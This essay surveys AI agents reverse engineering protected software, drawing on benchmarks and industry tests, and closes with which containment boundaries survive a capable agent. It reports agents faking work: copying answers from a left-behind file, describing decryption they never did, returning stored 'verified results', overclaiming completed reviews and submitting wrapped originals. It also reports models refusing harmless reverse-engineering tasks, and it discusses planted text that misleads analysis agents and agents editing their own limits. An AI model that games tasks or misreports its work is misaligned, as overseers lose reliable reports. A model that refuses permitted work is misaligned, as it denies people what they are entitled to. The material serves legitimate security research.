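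OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's announcement, puts Astra's 88.0% in the same row as 12.5% for Claude Opus 5, but the two scores come from different settings. Astra's is from the unconstrained setting, while Opus 5 scored its 12.5% in the public one, where Astra scored 82.3%. Astra would still be far ahead in a fair comparison, though Claude Opus 5.5 is much closer to it than that row might suggest.

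The results for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 show how much the setting can matter. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), they are the same model, but Mythos has more permissive safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Protection left Fable with almost no points in the public setting, while Mythos, in the unconstrained setting, fully solved nearly as large a share of protected binaries as of unprotected ones.

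The safeguards, the agent software and the budget all changed between the two settings, so the results can't show which of them limited Fable's performance. One score also counts tasks, while the other counts binaries with all six tasks complete. Even so, a developer who had seen only Fable's score of 0.32 would have greatly overestimated how well the protections hide a program from that model.

Reasoning effort had an even larger effect. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 5.8% of binaries in one attempt at medium effort and 55.8% at maximum effort, but it produced about eight times as much text at maximum. Astra solved 72.2% at medium effort, with about a seventh of the text that Sol produced at maximum.

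Some failures came from misunderstanding the task. When the developers added one sentence explaining how they would grade the malware clean-up, Opus 5.5 solved 82.1% of all binaries in one attempt, up from 76.3%. For both Claude models, the table uses the results with that sentence.

Newer models have come out since, announced in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) and documented in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026). The benchmark's results don't include them, so Astra's scores may not be the limit of what agents can now do.

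The benchmark's nineteen programs are a small sample, and large commercial products can have millions of lines of code. The developers describe their protection software as an early version, and they didn't test the commercial protectors that inspired parts of it. Doria and colleagues found that three agents scored within a point of the best people, but tested them on two small programs without these protections, so that study doesn't show how long the same packages would delay a person.

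### What four attempts should achieve

An agent that fails once can try again. If it has a probability p of solving a binary and each attempt is independent, the probability that it succeeds at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@k measures the share of tasks that an agent solves in at least one of k attempts. Astra's pass@1 is 88.0%, so it fails 12% of the time. If all binaries were equally hard, it would fail all four attempts on about 0.02% of them (0.12^4), and its pass@4 would be 99.98%. OpenAI reports a measured pass@4 of 99.2%.

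The difference is much larger for GPT-5.6 Sol. From its pass@1 of 55.9%, the formula predicts that it would solve 96.2% of the 262 binaries within four attempts, leaving about ten unsolved. It actually solved 68.7%, leaving 82 unsolved.

The formula goes wrong because some binaries are harder than others. A model that always solved 60 binaries out of 100 and never solved the other 40 would score 60% on both pass@1 and pass@1,000.

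Sol's results partly fit this pattern. In a single attempt, it solved 94% of the network and compression binaries, but only 20% of the malware and 12.5% of the games. Applying the formula to each type of program separately gives a pass@4 of about 76%, which accounts for roughly three-quarters of the gap between 96.2% and 68.7%. The rest comes from differences between binaries of the same type.

Sol solved every network and compression binary within four attempts, including all 64 protected ones. Except for one firmware binary, every binary it never solved was a game or malware. Among the games and malware, it never solved 28 of the 64 unprotected binaries and 53 of the 64 protected ones. Protection therefore left many more binaries unsolved, but only among programs that Sol already found hard.

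A developer therefore can't reliably judge a particular binary by an average success rate. If Sol solves a binary 94% of the time, it will almost certainly succeed within a few tries, but it may fail every try on another binary. The developer would have to test the actual binary more than once.

An agent that fails to reverse engineer a binary in four attempts may still succeed with more. If its chance of success is 10% on each attempt, it will fail all four about two-thirds of the time. Over 20 attempts, it has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

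Whether a model can solve a binary can also depend on its effort setting. At medium effort, Sol failed to solve 239 of the 262 binaries within four attempts, compared with 82 at maximum effort. Astra at maximum effort failed on only two, both protected versions of the game.

An agent can also learn from a binary without fully solving it. Sol completed 83.9% of the individual tasks at maximum effort but fully solved only 55.9% of binaries per attempt. In the public results from Vals AI, it fully solved no games but found an average of 3.5 of the six hidden behaviours. If a limit on an agent depends on one hidden fact, the agent may be able to get past it without finding the rest.

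### Someone has to pick the right attempt

Astra's pass@4 of 99.2% means that at least one of its four attempts was correct on almost every task. The benchmark's private grader identified the correct answer, but an agent working alone would have to recognise it without a grader, and SRE-Bench doesn't test whether any agent can.

For Astra, this table compares the number of successful attempts per binary with what the formula's assumptions would predict:

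| Successful attempts out of four | Binaries expected | Binaries measured |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 157 | 191 |
| Three | 86 | 33 |
| Two | 18 | 23 |
| One | 2 | 13 |
| None | 0 | 2 |

Every attempt was correct for 191 of the 262 binaries. Another 69 had both correct and incorrect attempts, and an attempt picked at random from these would be correct 57% of the time. Across all 262 binaries, picking at random gives a success rate of 88.0%, the same as making one attempt.

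Comparing the attempts might help identify the correct answer, since correct attempts could match each other. This would be least reliable for the 13 binaries with only one success, where the three wrong attempts could match each other instead.

An agent that puts more effort into a single attempt doesn't have to choose among several. Sol solved slightly more binaries with one attempt at maximum effort (55.8%) than with four attempts at the next level down (53.8%), and used less than half as much text. Astra did almost as well with one attempt at maximum effort as with four at medium effort, and used about half as much text.

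Whether an agent needs to choose between its answers depends on its task. Anyone who runs a password checker can see whether a guess is right, so an agent can discard its failures and keep the guess that works. For a defence like that, pass@4 is close to the real risk. An analyst checking whether a program hides anything dangerous gets no such confirmation, so pass@1 is the better guide. The same is true when a wrong answer has consequences, for example if a server locks the account or alerts its owner after the first failed attempt.

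## Secrets inside a program the agent can run

Elastic Security Labs didn't let the agent run the protected program in the Tigress test, but an agent that has a binary can usually run it. If the program produces a secret when it runs, the agent may be able to get it without understanding much of the code.

### Why running the program is enough

This short program contains a message in encrypted form:

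```python
def message():
    return decrypt(CIPHERTEXT, KEY)

def main():
    send(message())
```

Suppose `decrypt` uses AES-256, which nobody can break by trying keys, and an obfuscator has made the whole program unreadable. When the program runs, the decrypted message must be in the computer's memory at some point, because `send` needs it. Whoever controls the machine can pause the program then and read the message without finding the key or knowing how `decrypt` works.

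Better obfuscation wouldn't help, because even a perfectly obfuscated copy still has to produce the message.

Some programs use a secret without ever outputting it, such as a key for signing requests. Hiding this kind of secret is slightly more plausible in theory, since the 2001 proof only rules out a method that works for every program. But an agent that can run the program may not need the key. If it can get the program to sign any request, it has most of what the key would give it.

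The `unlock` function from the section on theory avoids the problem because the password comes from the user. A self-contained program gets no secrets from a user, server or separate hardware, so it lacks this protection.

Test designers face this problem when they leave a grading program where the agent can run it. Encrypting the expected answers stops the agent from finding them with a text search, but the grader has to decrypt them before it can compare them with the agent's answers. Storing only hashes of the answers works if the answers are long and unpredictable. It doesn't work for yes-or-no questions, which take at most two guesses, or for a grader that needs the full answer to give partial credit. A tool that logs in to a paid service with a built-in key also exposes that key to anyone who can watch the tool run.

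Recovering an encrypted secret by reading alone can be much harder. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation* (2026) tested whether models could find security-relevant text in obfuscated source code. Most models found all of it, even under advanced structural obfuscation. Once the text was encrypted, most missed more than 95% of it, even when the code contained the key. The results were nearly the same for AES-256 and the far weaker XOR encryption, so the cipher's strength didn't explain the failures. When the key is in the code, running the decryption routine reveals the text with either cipher.

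### Quarkslab's hidden strings

In early 2026, a customer told Quarkslab, a company that develops software protections, that language models had made obfuscation useless. The customer had a write-up in which a model reverse engineered one of its obfuscated libraries and recovered the hidden strings (text stored in a program). Quarkslab spent a couple of weeks testing the claim, and Salim (2026) described the results in August.

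The goal was to hide strings in a self-contained program so well that an agent working alone couldn't recover them. Quarkslab considered this challenge rigged, because a binary that contains everything needed to produce its own secrets is "broken by design". It therefore set a lower bar, counting the protection as successful if the agent used up 80 minutes, decided the task wasn't feasible, or stopped at a wrong answer. Quarkslab chose 80 minutes because agents were taking about 45 minutes on average to recover strings from protected code.

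The agent was Claude Code, which used Claude Opus 4.6 in most sessions and Opus 5 in the later ones. It had debuggers and the usual reverse-engineering tools, and had to deliver a script that recovered the strings. Quarkslab compiled the targets for ARM processors, while the agent's computer had a PC processor, so the agent couldn't run them directly but could use an emulator, which imitates one kind of processor on another.

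The first target was a tiny program with three messages. The second contained six strings, each encrypted with AES-256 under its own key, and derived all six keys from one master key. It printed a string only if the user supplied the right identifier, so starting the program alone revealed nothing. Quarkslab built several versions of each program, ranging from no protection to its full set of protections.

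The agent worked nearly the same way every time. It disassembled the binary, found the encrypted data and the routines that used it, translated those routines into Python and ran them. When the code was too tangled to translate, the agent ran parts of the original instead. Salim gives the example of 1,700 XOR instructions scattered through 67 kilobytes of control-flow noise. A person or an agent has little reason to work through that if they can run the decoder.

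In Quarkslab's tests, the agents bypassed every protection instead of defeating it. This held for every model Quarkslab tried, up to Opus 5.

The line between defeating a protection and bypassing it isn't always clear, and the difference matters little to a company that has lost a secret. In one session, the agent translated some disguised arithmetic into Python and found that the result didn't depend on a particular variable, which revealed the hidden string. The agent had defeated the disguised arithmetic but ignored the scrambled control flow around it.

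Quarkslab asked for the strings, and running the decoder was the easiest way to get them, which may be why the agents bypassed the protections. An agent that had to deliver readable code would have more reason to remove the obfuscation. The abstract of a talk at Recon (2026), a reverse-engineering conference, describes agents as unusually well suited to that task because they can automate common simplification steps and apply them across a whole program.

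Salim calls the experiment exploratory and doesn't report success rates or the number of runs. The experiment is good evidence of how agents approach such programs, but it doesn't show how long each protection delayed them.

### Correct answers and invented methods

Sometimes the easiest way to get a secret was to bypass the binary. Quarkslab had left the list of hidden strings in one of the workspaces. The agent found the file, returned the correct strings, and wrote a fluent account of an AES decryption it had never carried out. In a follow-up with an Android app, the agent could not recover a secret held on a server until it reached the server by a path Quarkslab had left open.

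Some of the agents' scripts worked as described, but others got the right answer by a different method from the one described. One script was described as using emulation, but it never loaded an emulator and just printed the string. According to the session's transcript, the agent had worked out the string another way and quietly dropped the emulation. When Quarkslab asked for a version that matched the description, the agent couldn't get one to work.

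Other scripts were worse, including one with a fallback that returned a stored answer labelled as a "verified result". Some answers came from an earlier session on a similar-looking program that happened to contain the same string.

This makes it hard to measure how well a protection works. If an agent copies the answer from a file, a researcher who trusts its report will conclude that the protection failed, even though the agent never tested it. Benkraouda and colleagues also found signs that agents took shortcuts on their puzzles. On the easier collection, agents had recognised the algorithm in 77% of successful runs, compared with 95% of failed ones. Many of the successful agents had apparently found the answer without a full analysis.

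Agents also misreport ordinary work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 models up to five file-review tasks each. All the files fit in every model's context window, and the instructions didn't encourage the agents to lie. In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent didn't open every file, even though seeing one line unique to a file counted as opening it.

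The agents' reports were misleading in 80.4% of those incomplete runs. In most of these, the agent claimed a complete review, and in the rest it didn't mention that the review was incomplete. Claude Opus 5 admitted this in 25 of its 61 incomplete runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in only 3 of 59. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

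Reports from real software projects have the same problem. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports with records of what the agents had done and found that 37% contained at least one claim that was false or that the records didn't support. They also built a detector, based on GPT-6 Astra, that compares a report with the agent's earlier actions. It scored 93% on a measure that gives faithful and unfaithful reports equal weight. The same model scored about 13 points lower when given a one-line request to look for unfaithful claims.

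An agent's confident report that it decrypted a program is weak evidence that it did. Anyone testing a protection should therefore rely on the log of the agent's actions, and keep that log where the agent can't edit it.

### A cost multiplier

Quarkslab concluded that obfuscation is "a great cost multiplier" but isn't security. It denies that agents have made obfuscation pointless, partly because no agent turned any of the protected programs back into readable code. The protections also led some agents to confident but wrong conclusions and forced others to run the code because reading it wasn't productive. A running program can check whether someone is watching it.

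Salim argues that agents and people struggle with the same things, such as very long records of a program's execution and results that depend on something they can't fully observe. He thinks the main change is that agents can get more work done, since they can work in parallel and overnight.

Quarkslab has a commercial interest in protections, but it also reports that agents recovered strings despite them, so its account isn't simply a defence of its own work. The argument that protections multiply an attacker's costs seems right, but a multiplier helps little when the original cost is tiny. In the Tigress test, even a custom virtual machine raised the price of a solution to only $6. The argument is also weaker because an agent can be left running on a tedious job that a person might abandon after a day.

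Quarkslab suggests that future protections make the secret depend on something the attacker's environment can't reproduce, and make every failure look like a success. It hasn't reported a test of the complete design. The idea could work against someone who copies a program to another machine. It's less promising for a program in an agent's own workspace, because the program has to produce the correct secret there for its legitimate user. An agent that controls that machine already has the right environment, unless part of it is in separate hardware that the agent can't read.

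### Protections tuned against one model

Elastic Security Labs used Claude Opus 4.6 to develop protections against the same model. The researchers gave each version of a program to a fresh copy of the model, read its reasoning to see what had helped it, and changed the program accordingly. They hid the same password checker as in the Tigress test, and again the agent couldn't run it.

The first of three designs wrapped the checker in 100,000 layers of encryption. The second hid it inside a modified copy of a well-known encryption library, in a program that appeared only to encrypt text. The third split the checker into 20 pieces and scattered them among 3,000 similar functions.

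| Design | Earlier versions | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Layers of encryption | Not solved ($1.50, 10 minutes) | Not solved ($9.67, 56 minutes) |
| Checker hidden in a library | Solved | Not solved ($5.20, 12 minutes) |
| Checker scattered among functions | Solved ($2.56, under 12 minutes) | Not solved ($8.83, 46 minutes) |

The agent understood the encryption scheme both times, but the layers exhausted its budget. A processor can run the program in about 55 milliseconds, while the agent had to reproduce each step in a much slower script. Elastic Security Labs expects this advantage to be short-lived as more agents get tools for running programs. Quarkslab's agents already had such tools.

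The hidden checker came closest to real deception. The agent solved all six earlier versions. On the seventh, the researchers told it to look for a hidden checker, but it noticed only that something was odd. Without that hint, it accepted the program's innocent explanation and soon stopped. The researchers doubt that this design would delay a skilled person for five minutes under the same restrictions.

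Other attempts to mislead the agent did little. A decoy cipher in the first design made the agent's task slightly harder, and the agent seemed to ignore misleading text in the third. The researchers also hid instructions in some programs to make the agent stop early or reach a wrong conclusion, but none worked on Opus 4.6.

Revising a program until the agent fails can make the final version look stronger than it is. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of solving any version, and none of the changes makes a difference. If researchers test seven versions once each, there is a 92% chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.7^7). Luck is a less likely explanation for the hidden checker's result, because the agent failed to solve its seventh version both with and without the hint. The results show only one run for the final version of the scattered checker.

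A protection that works on one model may affect another differently. In tests by Benkraouda and colleagues, the Codex model gave up in 98% of its failures, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran out of budget in 95% of its own. A program designed to waste an agent's budget would waste less of it if the agent gave up early.

### False clues

In *Towards LLM-Resistant Software Protection*, a paper from a February 2026 workshop at the NDSS security conference, Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues studied where agents fail. They gave three agents 24 puzzles from 2025 hacking competitions, with up to three attempts at each. At least one agent solved 21 of them.

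Three of the puzzles used misdirection, with mixed results:

- All three agents solved one puzzle within 12 minutes.
- Another contained numbers that suggested the wrong cipher. Claude Code and Codex failed it, but ChatGPT-5.2 Pro solved it in 135 minutes.
- In the last one, the decompiler's output made it look as if the program used a decoy function that never runs. Only Claude Code solved it, and only when it had no decompiler.

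Nishizaka and colleagues used the logs to identify four weaknesses in the agents. Agents assumed that unfamiliar code followed familiar patterns, trusted tool output and their own guesses too readily, lost track of evidence in long runs, and stuck to failing plans. The false clues mainly exploited misplaced trust. But agents solved one of the three puzzles easily, so adding a false clue doesn't reliably protect a program.

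Quarkslab misled its agents partly by accident. One agent saw "sh2", short for "string hider, version 2", in a filename and spent time looking for a decoder for the SH-2, a 1990s Hitachi processor. In other sessions, agents mistook Quarkslab's anti-tamper checks for spyware and sometimes invented evidence that they were.

Such mistakes can delay an attacker, but they can also hurt the software's maker. Companies also use language models to screen software for malware, so a legitimate program that looks like spyware to an attacker's agent may look the same to a customer's screening model.

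False clues can also work even if they don't fool the agent for long. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*, added decoys to the source code of 33 open-source projects. Each decoy looks like a security flaw, but no input can trigger it. The defender can prove this with private information, but an agent with only the code would have to solve a hard mathematical problem to be sure.

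With five decoys in each test copy, five models found between 38.7% and 60.4% fewer real flaws within a fixed budget. One of them, Qwen3.8-Flash, still found 37.2% fewer when the researchers warned it about decoys. An agent that suspects a decoy must either spend time checking it or risk skipping a real flaw.

This is the best evidence here for a form of misdirection that could survive better models, because it doesn't depend only on an agent's gullibility. However, the agents could read the source code, and they were looking for as many flaws as possible. Halving the number of flaws they find gives little protection if one flaw is enough to get past a limit. Decoys also can't hide a secret that the program reveals when it runs. Zhang and colleagues similarly point out that obfuscation doesn't stop an agent from testing its guesses by running the program.

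### Text written to mislead the model

Programs can also contain text meant only to influence a model. *Automatically Attacking Software Reverse Engineering AI Agents* (Crawford, Phillips and McClure, 2026) showed in a proof of concept that this text could make a model misinterpret a decompiled program without changing what the program does. *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks Against Software Reverse Engineering* (Crawford and McClure, 2026) then tested ways to detect such text.

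Detection worked only partly. According to *When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), Crawford and McClure caught all 20 attacks in the programs' lists of strings, but only 15 of 24 affected functions in decompiled code. Attacks adapted to avoid their classifier succeeded in 13 of 20 cases.

Santos-Grueiro tested defences that don't depend on recognising the planted text, using GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 20 programs each. When the planted text was mixed in with the rest of the model's input, the models proposed an unsafe action in 35 of 40 cases, compared with none for clean programs. Marking everything from the binary as data reduced this to 15. Software outside the model then checked each proposed action against what the analyst had authorised. It blocked all 15 unsafe proposals and allowed all 40 matching requests from the analyst.

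In another test, the same two models used real analysis tools on 16 other programs. The planted text reached them in all 32 sessions, but neither model proposed the unsafe action. The effect of such text depends heavily on how the surrounding software presents it, so a high success rate in one set-up may not carry over to another.

Planted text can mislead a model without giving it instructions. If three tools display the same false statement from a binary, they can look like three independent sources. In the experiment with real tools, a rule that counted each tool's record separately accepted a false claim in all 32 cases. A stricter rule, which counted records with a common origin only once, accepted none of the false claims and all 32 true ones.

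These results are discouraging for defenders who hope planted text will stop an agent, because whoever runs the agent can add both checks without waiting for a better model.

### After the next model comes out

None of these studies tests the same misdirection on several generations of models, so the evidence of how long it keeps working is only indirect. Benkraouda and colleagues expect the next generation to supersede their scores, although they think that understanding the code will remain harder than the mechanical steps. SRE-Bench is another reason not to assume that misdirection will last, since protections that nearly stopped Claude Fable 5.1 in the public setting had little effect on GPT-6 Astra's score.

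A defence can also fail against the same model if the agent gets better tools or a larger budget. An emulator lets the agent run code that it previously had to work through by hand, and a larger budget lets it explore more dead ends. False clues may mislead an agent for longer when they take a lot of work to check, but an agent that can test its answers can discard the wrong ones they lead to.

An attacker who can't extract a secret today can also keep the file and try again with the next model. The company can release a better-protected version of its program, but it can't change the copies that people have already saved.

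## Changing and rebuilding programs without their source

Some software restricts its users without hiding anything from them. For example, the owner of a television knows that it shows an advert at start-up, but may be unable to change the software that does it. In autumn 2026, people began using agents to make this kind of change to devices they owned, and one security company had agents rebuild whole applications from the files that the applications' developers had shipped.

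### How much an agent has to understand

To change a program, an agent may only have to find the right place to edit, while explaining it requires working out what the important parts do and how they fit together. In the discount function, changing two bytes moved the threshold from 50.00 to 100.00. An agent can make that change without knowing what the second input means or how the code divides by ten.

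A change is also easy to test, because the agent can run the program and see whether the limit is gone. The newsletter article *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026) gives this ease of testing as a reason agents have done well at modifying games. It reports that players have already used agents to remove long-standing restrictions.

Some changes take more work because the program checks the same limit in several places, or stops running if its own code has changed. An edit can also break a feature that nobody tries until later. But the agent still only needs to understand the code connected with the limit, which may be a tiny part of the program.

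Rebuilding a program is much harder, because the new version has to do everything the original does. Suppose a test suite has 770 tests and a rebuilt program has a 99% chance of passing each one. If the tests are independent, its chance of passing all of them is 0.99^770, or about 0.04%. Even at 99.9% per test, the chance is only 46%. Real failures tend to cluster because one bug can fail many tests. That makes the true odds better, but the rebuilt program still has to be right almost everywhere.

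### Televisions, mirrors and baby monitors

Reverse Engineer Anything is an open-source project that connects coding agents, such as Claude Code and Codex, to tools such as Ghidra and IDA. Developers can use it to inspect binaries, trace function calls and investigate how an application implements a feature, according to InfoQ's *Reverse Engineer Anything Project Brings AI Agents to Binary Analysis* (2026). More than 342,000 people had starred it on GitHub by 20 October, Koebler reported in *‘Reverse-Engineer Anything’ Is the New Wild West of AI* (2026).

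Koebler also describes people using agents to remove adverts from baby monitors, turn picture frames into calendars and revive Lululemon smart mirrors that had stopped working. Dozens of people used agents to replace the software on their televisions.

In a widely shared post, someone described fixing their parents' television, which showed an advert before opening Netflix. They gave Claude Code the model number, and in one afternoon it found the television on the home network, removed 25 of the manufacturer's software packages and wrote a new home screen. Nothing in the post suggests that the agent had to understand the software it removed.

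Other people wanted to copy the software. Someone who claims to make guitar pedals said that AI had decompiled three competitors' products within 72 hours, and that they could in theory resell the copies.

These are mostly social media posts by people for whom it worked, so we can't tell from them how often agents fail or damage a device. Koebler points out that hobbyists could already do much of this with software written by people, some of whom had spent hundreds of hours on it. It seems to take less time and skill with agents.

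Mike Nolan, who studies the politics of open-source software, told Koebler that companies may not adopt AI-made clones, because software takes a lot of maintenance and the clones may be unreliable. This is a good reason to doubt that clones will replace commercial products soon. It's a weaker reason to expect restrictions on software to hold, since someone who removes a restriction may need the altered program to work only once.

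### Intezer's three rebuilt programs

In November 2026, the security company Intezer reported that agents had rebuilt source code for the messaging app Slack, Apple's file manager Finder, and a sample of TinyTurla-NG, a backdoor (malware that lets an intruder control a computer remotely). *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* (Zorz, 2026) describes the project. The agents worked from the shipped programs and the vendors' documentation.

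Intezer required the new source code to be clean and readable enough for people to maintain, and the program to behave exactly like the original. The agents also had to write all the code themselves, without bundling anyone else's libraries.

Intezer considered the backdoor the hardest of the three. GPT-5.6 Sol made the engineering decisions, with Kimi K3 in three supporting roles, and together they produced about 3,100 lines of source code. The compiled result looks very much like the original:

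| | Original backdoor | Rebuilt backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| File size | 291,840 bytes | 296,960 bytes |
| Functions | 1,041 | 1,072 |

BinDiff, a tool that compares the structure of binaries, matched 1,034 of the original functions and rated the two files 92.8% similar. The researchers call this "a statement about shape", and programs with the same shape can behave differently. If an agent rebuilt the discount function with 9999 in place of 4999, its structure would be identical but some customers would pay more.

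Intezer therefore checked behaviour separately by translating each original function and its rebuilt counterpart into a more readable form and comparing them. This can catch a wrong number that a structural comparison misses. But it compares the code of individual functions, so it's weaker evidence than running both programs on the same inputs would be.

The rebuilt Slack ran well enough for the researchers to add a feature that uses a small, locally run AI model to suggest text as the user types. Adding a feature is a useful test of the source code, because code that nobody can follow is hard to extend without breaking something.

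Slack's client contains more than 500,000 functions, but most come from third-party libraries, which Claude identified. The client code was also minified, with names shortened and spacing removed, but minified code is much closer to ordinary source code than machine code is. The backdoor is therefore better evidence about binaries, even though it's far smaller.

The agents couldn't download Slack's server, so they wrote a compatible one, working from the documentation and the real app's network traffic. Someone with both programs could run a private messaging service that works like Slack, but wouldn't get any of the accounts or messages on Slack's own servers.

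The rebuilt Finder is less complete. It still has gaps in how it handles online-only files, sync status and actions that rely on other macOS services. Intezer hasn't published how long any of the rebuilds took or what they cost, so it's unclear whether copying Slack this way is cheaper than having agents write a similar app from scratch.

Intezer recommends encryption and obfuscation to "raise the bar" for agents. These probably do make reverse engineering harder, but the protections in SRE-Bench raised GPT-6 Astra's cost per binary by only about $6.

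### Rebuilding a program without reading it

Intezer's agents could read the code they were copying. In ProgramBench, Yang and colleagues tested whether agents could rebuild a program just by using it.

Each agent gets the program, its documentation, and any test files it couldn't reasonably make, such as images. It can write the new version in any language. The 200 original programs range from 212 lines of code to 2.7 million, with a median of 8,635, and include the database SQLite and the video tool FFmpeg.

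Yang and colleagues banned decompilers and similar tools because they wanted to measure whether agents could work out a program's behaviour and design their own software to match it. An agent with a decompiler could turn the original program back into code and copy its design.

Execute-only permissions enforce most of this ban. The instructions also list the forbidden methods, partly so that agents don't waste time trying ones that can't work.

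Hidden tests then compare the new program with the original. The median program has 770 tests, and an agent must pass all of them to solve the task. None of the nine models in the May 2026 paper solved any task. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs, and six models didn't reach 95% on any program.

The agents submitted their work voluntarily in 98% of runs, so they weren't running out of time. GPT-5.4 used a median of only 17 commands per program and often wrote nearly all its code in one step, so it stopped too early. Claude Sonnet 4.6 persisted much longer, with a median of 868 commands, but still reached 95% on only 1.6% of programs.

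The score of zero lasted less than a week. On 12 May, Lieret (2026), one of ProgramBench's creators, announced that GPT-5.5 had solved a task for the first time, once in C and once in Python, at two effort settings. This was only one of the 200 tasks, but newer models have scored far higher than GPT-5.5 on SRE-Bench, so the May scores are probably a poor guide to what agents can rebuild now.

### What observation can miss

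Running a program shows only what it does on the inputs someone has tried. Suppose the discount function also made any order of exactly 7,316.42 free. In the decompiled code, this would be one extra condition. Someone who could only run the function would have to search 4.3 billion possible inputs for that price, which would take about 25 days on average at a thousand tries a second. Repeatedly halving the range quickly finds the 50.00 threshold, but it doesn't work for an isolated value.

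ProgramBench mostly avoids this problem. Yang and colleagues checked all 200 tasks and found no test that used an undocumented command or option. By contrast, the games in SRE-Bench contain behaviours that ordinary play never triggers, so an agent usually has to read the code to find them. A model can therefore do badly on ProgramBench and still be good at reading binaries.

Working from observation also lets the agent get around obfuscation, which doesn't change a program's behaviour. Execute-only permissions don't prevent this kind of copying either.

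### A restriction in software the agent can edit

Suppose a company gives an agent a purchasing tool that rejects orders above $100. If the agent can write to the tool's file, it can change the cap even without the source code. Machine code only makes the cap harder to find. Code signing can stop a computer from running the edited file, but only if the agent can't also change the computer's signature checks.

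The company could make the file read-only, but the agent might then write its own purchasing tool. That would be far easier than a ProgramBench task because the new tool would only have to place orders, not match the old one.

Whether the new tool works depends on what else it needs. If the original pays with a card number that the agent can read, the new tool can use the same number and ignore the cap. If a separate payment service keeps the card number and applies the cap to every order, the cap still applies to the new tool.

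In all of these demonstrations, people asked for the changes, and no agent removed a restriction on itself. The results therefore show what agents can do, not what they would do unprompted. But agents sometimes take shortcuts that nobody asked for. In early trials of ProgramBench, a few agents submitted the original program inside a thin wrapper as their own work. Yang and colleagues now delete every copy of the original before grading.

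### Refusals in place of unreadable code

Most people use the strongest models through the companies that made them, and those companies can refuse to help with reverse engineering. OpenAI had reason to be cautious with Astra, which reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's own risk framework and, according to OpenAI, needed stronger safeguards.

Refusals are the main reason why only 181 of Astra's 262 public SRE-Bench runs produced a gradable answer. The results in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* show an odd pattern:

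| Type of program | Astra's runs | Gradable |
|---|---|---|
| Games and firmware | 70 | 0 |
| Network clients, compressors and malware | 192 | 181 |

Refusing the firmware tasks makes some sense, because they involve taking control of a locked device. Refusing the game tasks makes less sense, because they only ask for hidden features in a dungeon game, and Astra did almost all the work on imitation malware. A game publisher might welcome these refusals, but couldn't have predicted them and has no guarantee that the next model will refuse the same tasks.

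Anthropic's safeguards have also blocked harmless tests. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Claude Fable 5 refused some prompts from independent evaluators or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5's fallback rate on ProgramBench was 100%, so the benchmark couldn't score the model on its own. ProgramBench forbids decompilers, but its instructions begin by calling it a reverse-engineering benchmark, and that phrase may have been enough to trigger the safeguards.

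Koebler reported in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'* (2026) that by November, people working on their own devices were having similar trouble. Several said that safety checks in Claude Code had stopped their projects. One person who had used Codex on Samsung televisions said they were banned for "cyber abuse", and others said they were warned or restricted after asking Codex to reverse engineer hardware or their own code.

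Koebler thinks large AI companies are protecting other large companies from their customers. Tarun Gogineni, an engineer at OpenAI, responded to complaints by saying that the blocks were "mostly accidental", that OpenAI doesn't prohibit reverse engineering with Codex, and that a fix was on the way. The uneven refusals in SRE-Bench fit Gogineni's explanation better, at least for OpenAI. His explanation also means OpenAI is trying to remove many of its refusals, which is bad news for anyone who hopes they will protect their software.

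Refusals also don't count as containment, because they depend on the model's cooperation. An account ban takes effect on the provider's servers, where the agent can't edit it, but providers design bans to stop customers who misuse a model. An agent that changes one number in its own purchasing tool may look like any other agent editing code, so there's little reason to expect a ban to stop it.

### Open-weight models

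People can also avoid a provider's checks by running an open-weight model themselves. No company can then close their account, and they can modify the model if it refuses a request. Koebler found that people who reverse engineer devices were already moving toward these models. He expects this shift to put such reverse engineering out of reach of many ordinary users, since running a capable model locally takes more skill and equipment.

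The protection that refusals still offer depends on how good these models are. Kimi K3 scored within a point of the best people on two small programs and helped rebuild Intezer's backdoor. But in SRE-Bench, which didn't test Kimi K3, the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.2 always gave a gradable answer but solved almost nothing.

For now, taking apart a large, heavily protected program probably requires a model that a provider controls, but taking apart a small or unprotected one probably doesn't. Many of the restrictions in tools and household devices are likely to be in small or unprotected programs. The gap between open-weight and provider-controlled models on harder programs may not last long. Over three models, OpenAI went from solving very few of the graded SRE-Bench binaries to most of them, and open-weight models could make a similar jump.

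Who chooses the model also matters. A company that sells software to the public has to assume that an attacker will pick whichever capable model refuses least. But if a company runs its own agent, it can choose a model that tends to refuse to tamper with its limits, and less cautious models elsewhere don't change how that agent behaves. The company would still rely on the agent's cooperation, and would have to test for that cooperation again each time it changed models.

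## Which guarantees hold when the agent can read everything

A limit that has to work whether or not an agent cooperates can't depend on a model's refusals, and the SRE-Bench results make unreadable code a risky substitute. A useful test of any alternative is whether it would still hold if the agent had all the source code that implements it and every file that comes with that code, but not keys stored elsewhere.

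This is Kerckhoffs's principle applied to containment. These are the answers for the main kinds of boundary:

| Boundary | Still holds? | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Key or password inside the program | No | Nobody finds it |
| Hidden rule | No | Nobody works it out |
| Check in software the agent can edit | No | Nobody finds what to change |
| File permissions | Yes | The agent isn't an administrator, and the operating system enforces the permissions correctly |
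| Digital signature | Yes | The signing key stays secret, and the agent can't replace the software that checks signatures |
| Secure boot | Yes | Nobody can change the first code that runs |
| Key on a server | Yes | The agent can't get into the server, and the server refuses improper requests |
| Key in a hardware module | Yes | The module never reveals the key and limits how it is used |
| Trusted execution environment | Yes | The chip maker is trustworthy, and nobody tampers with the hardware |
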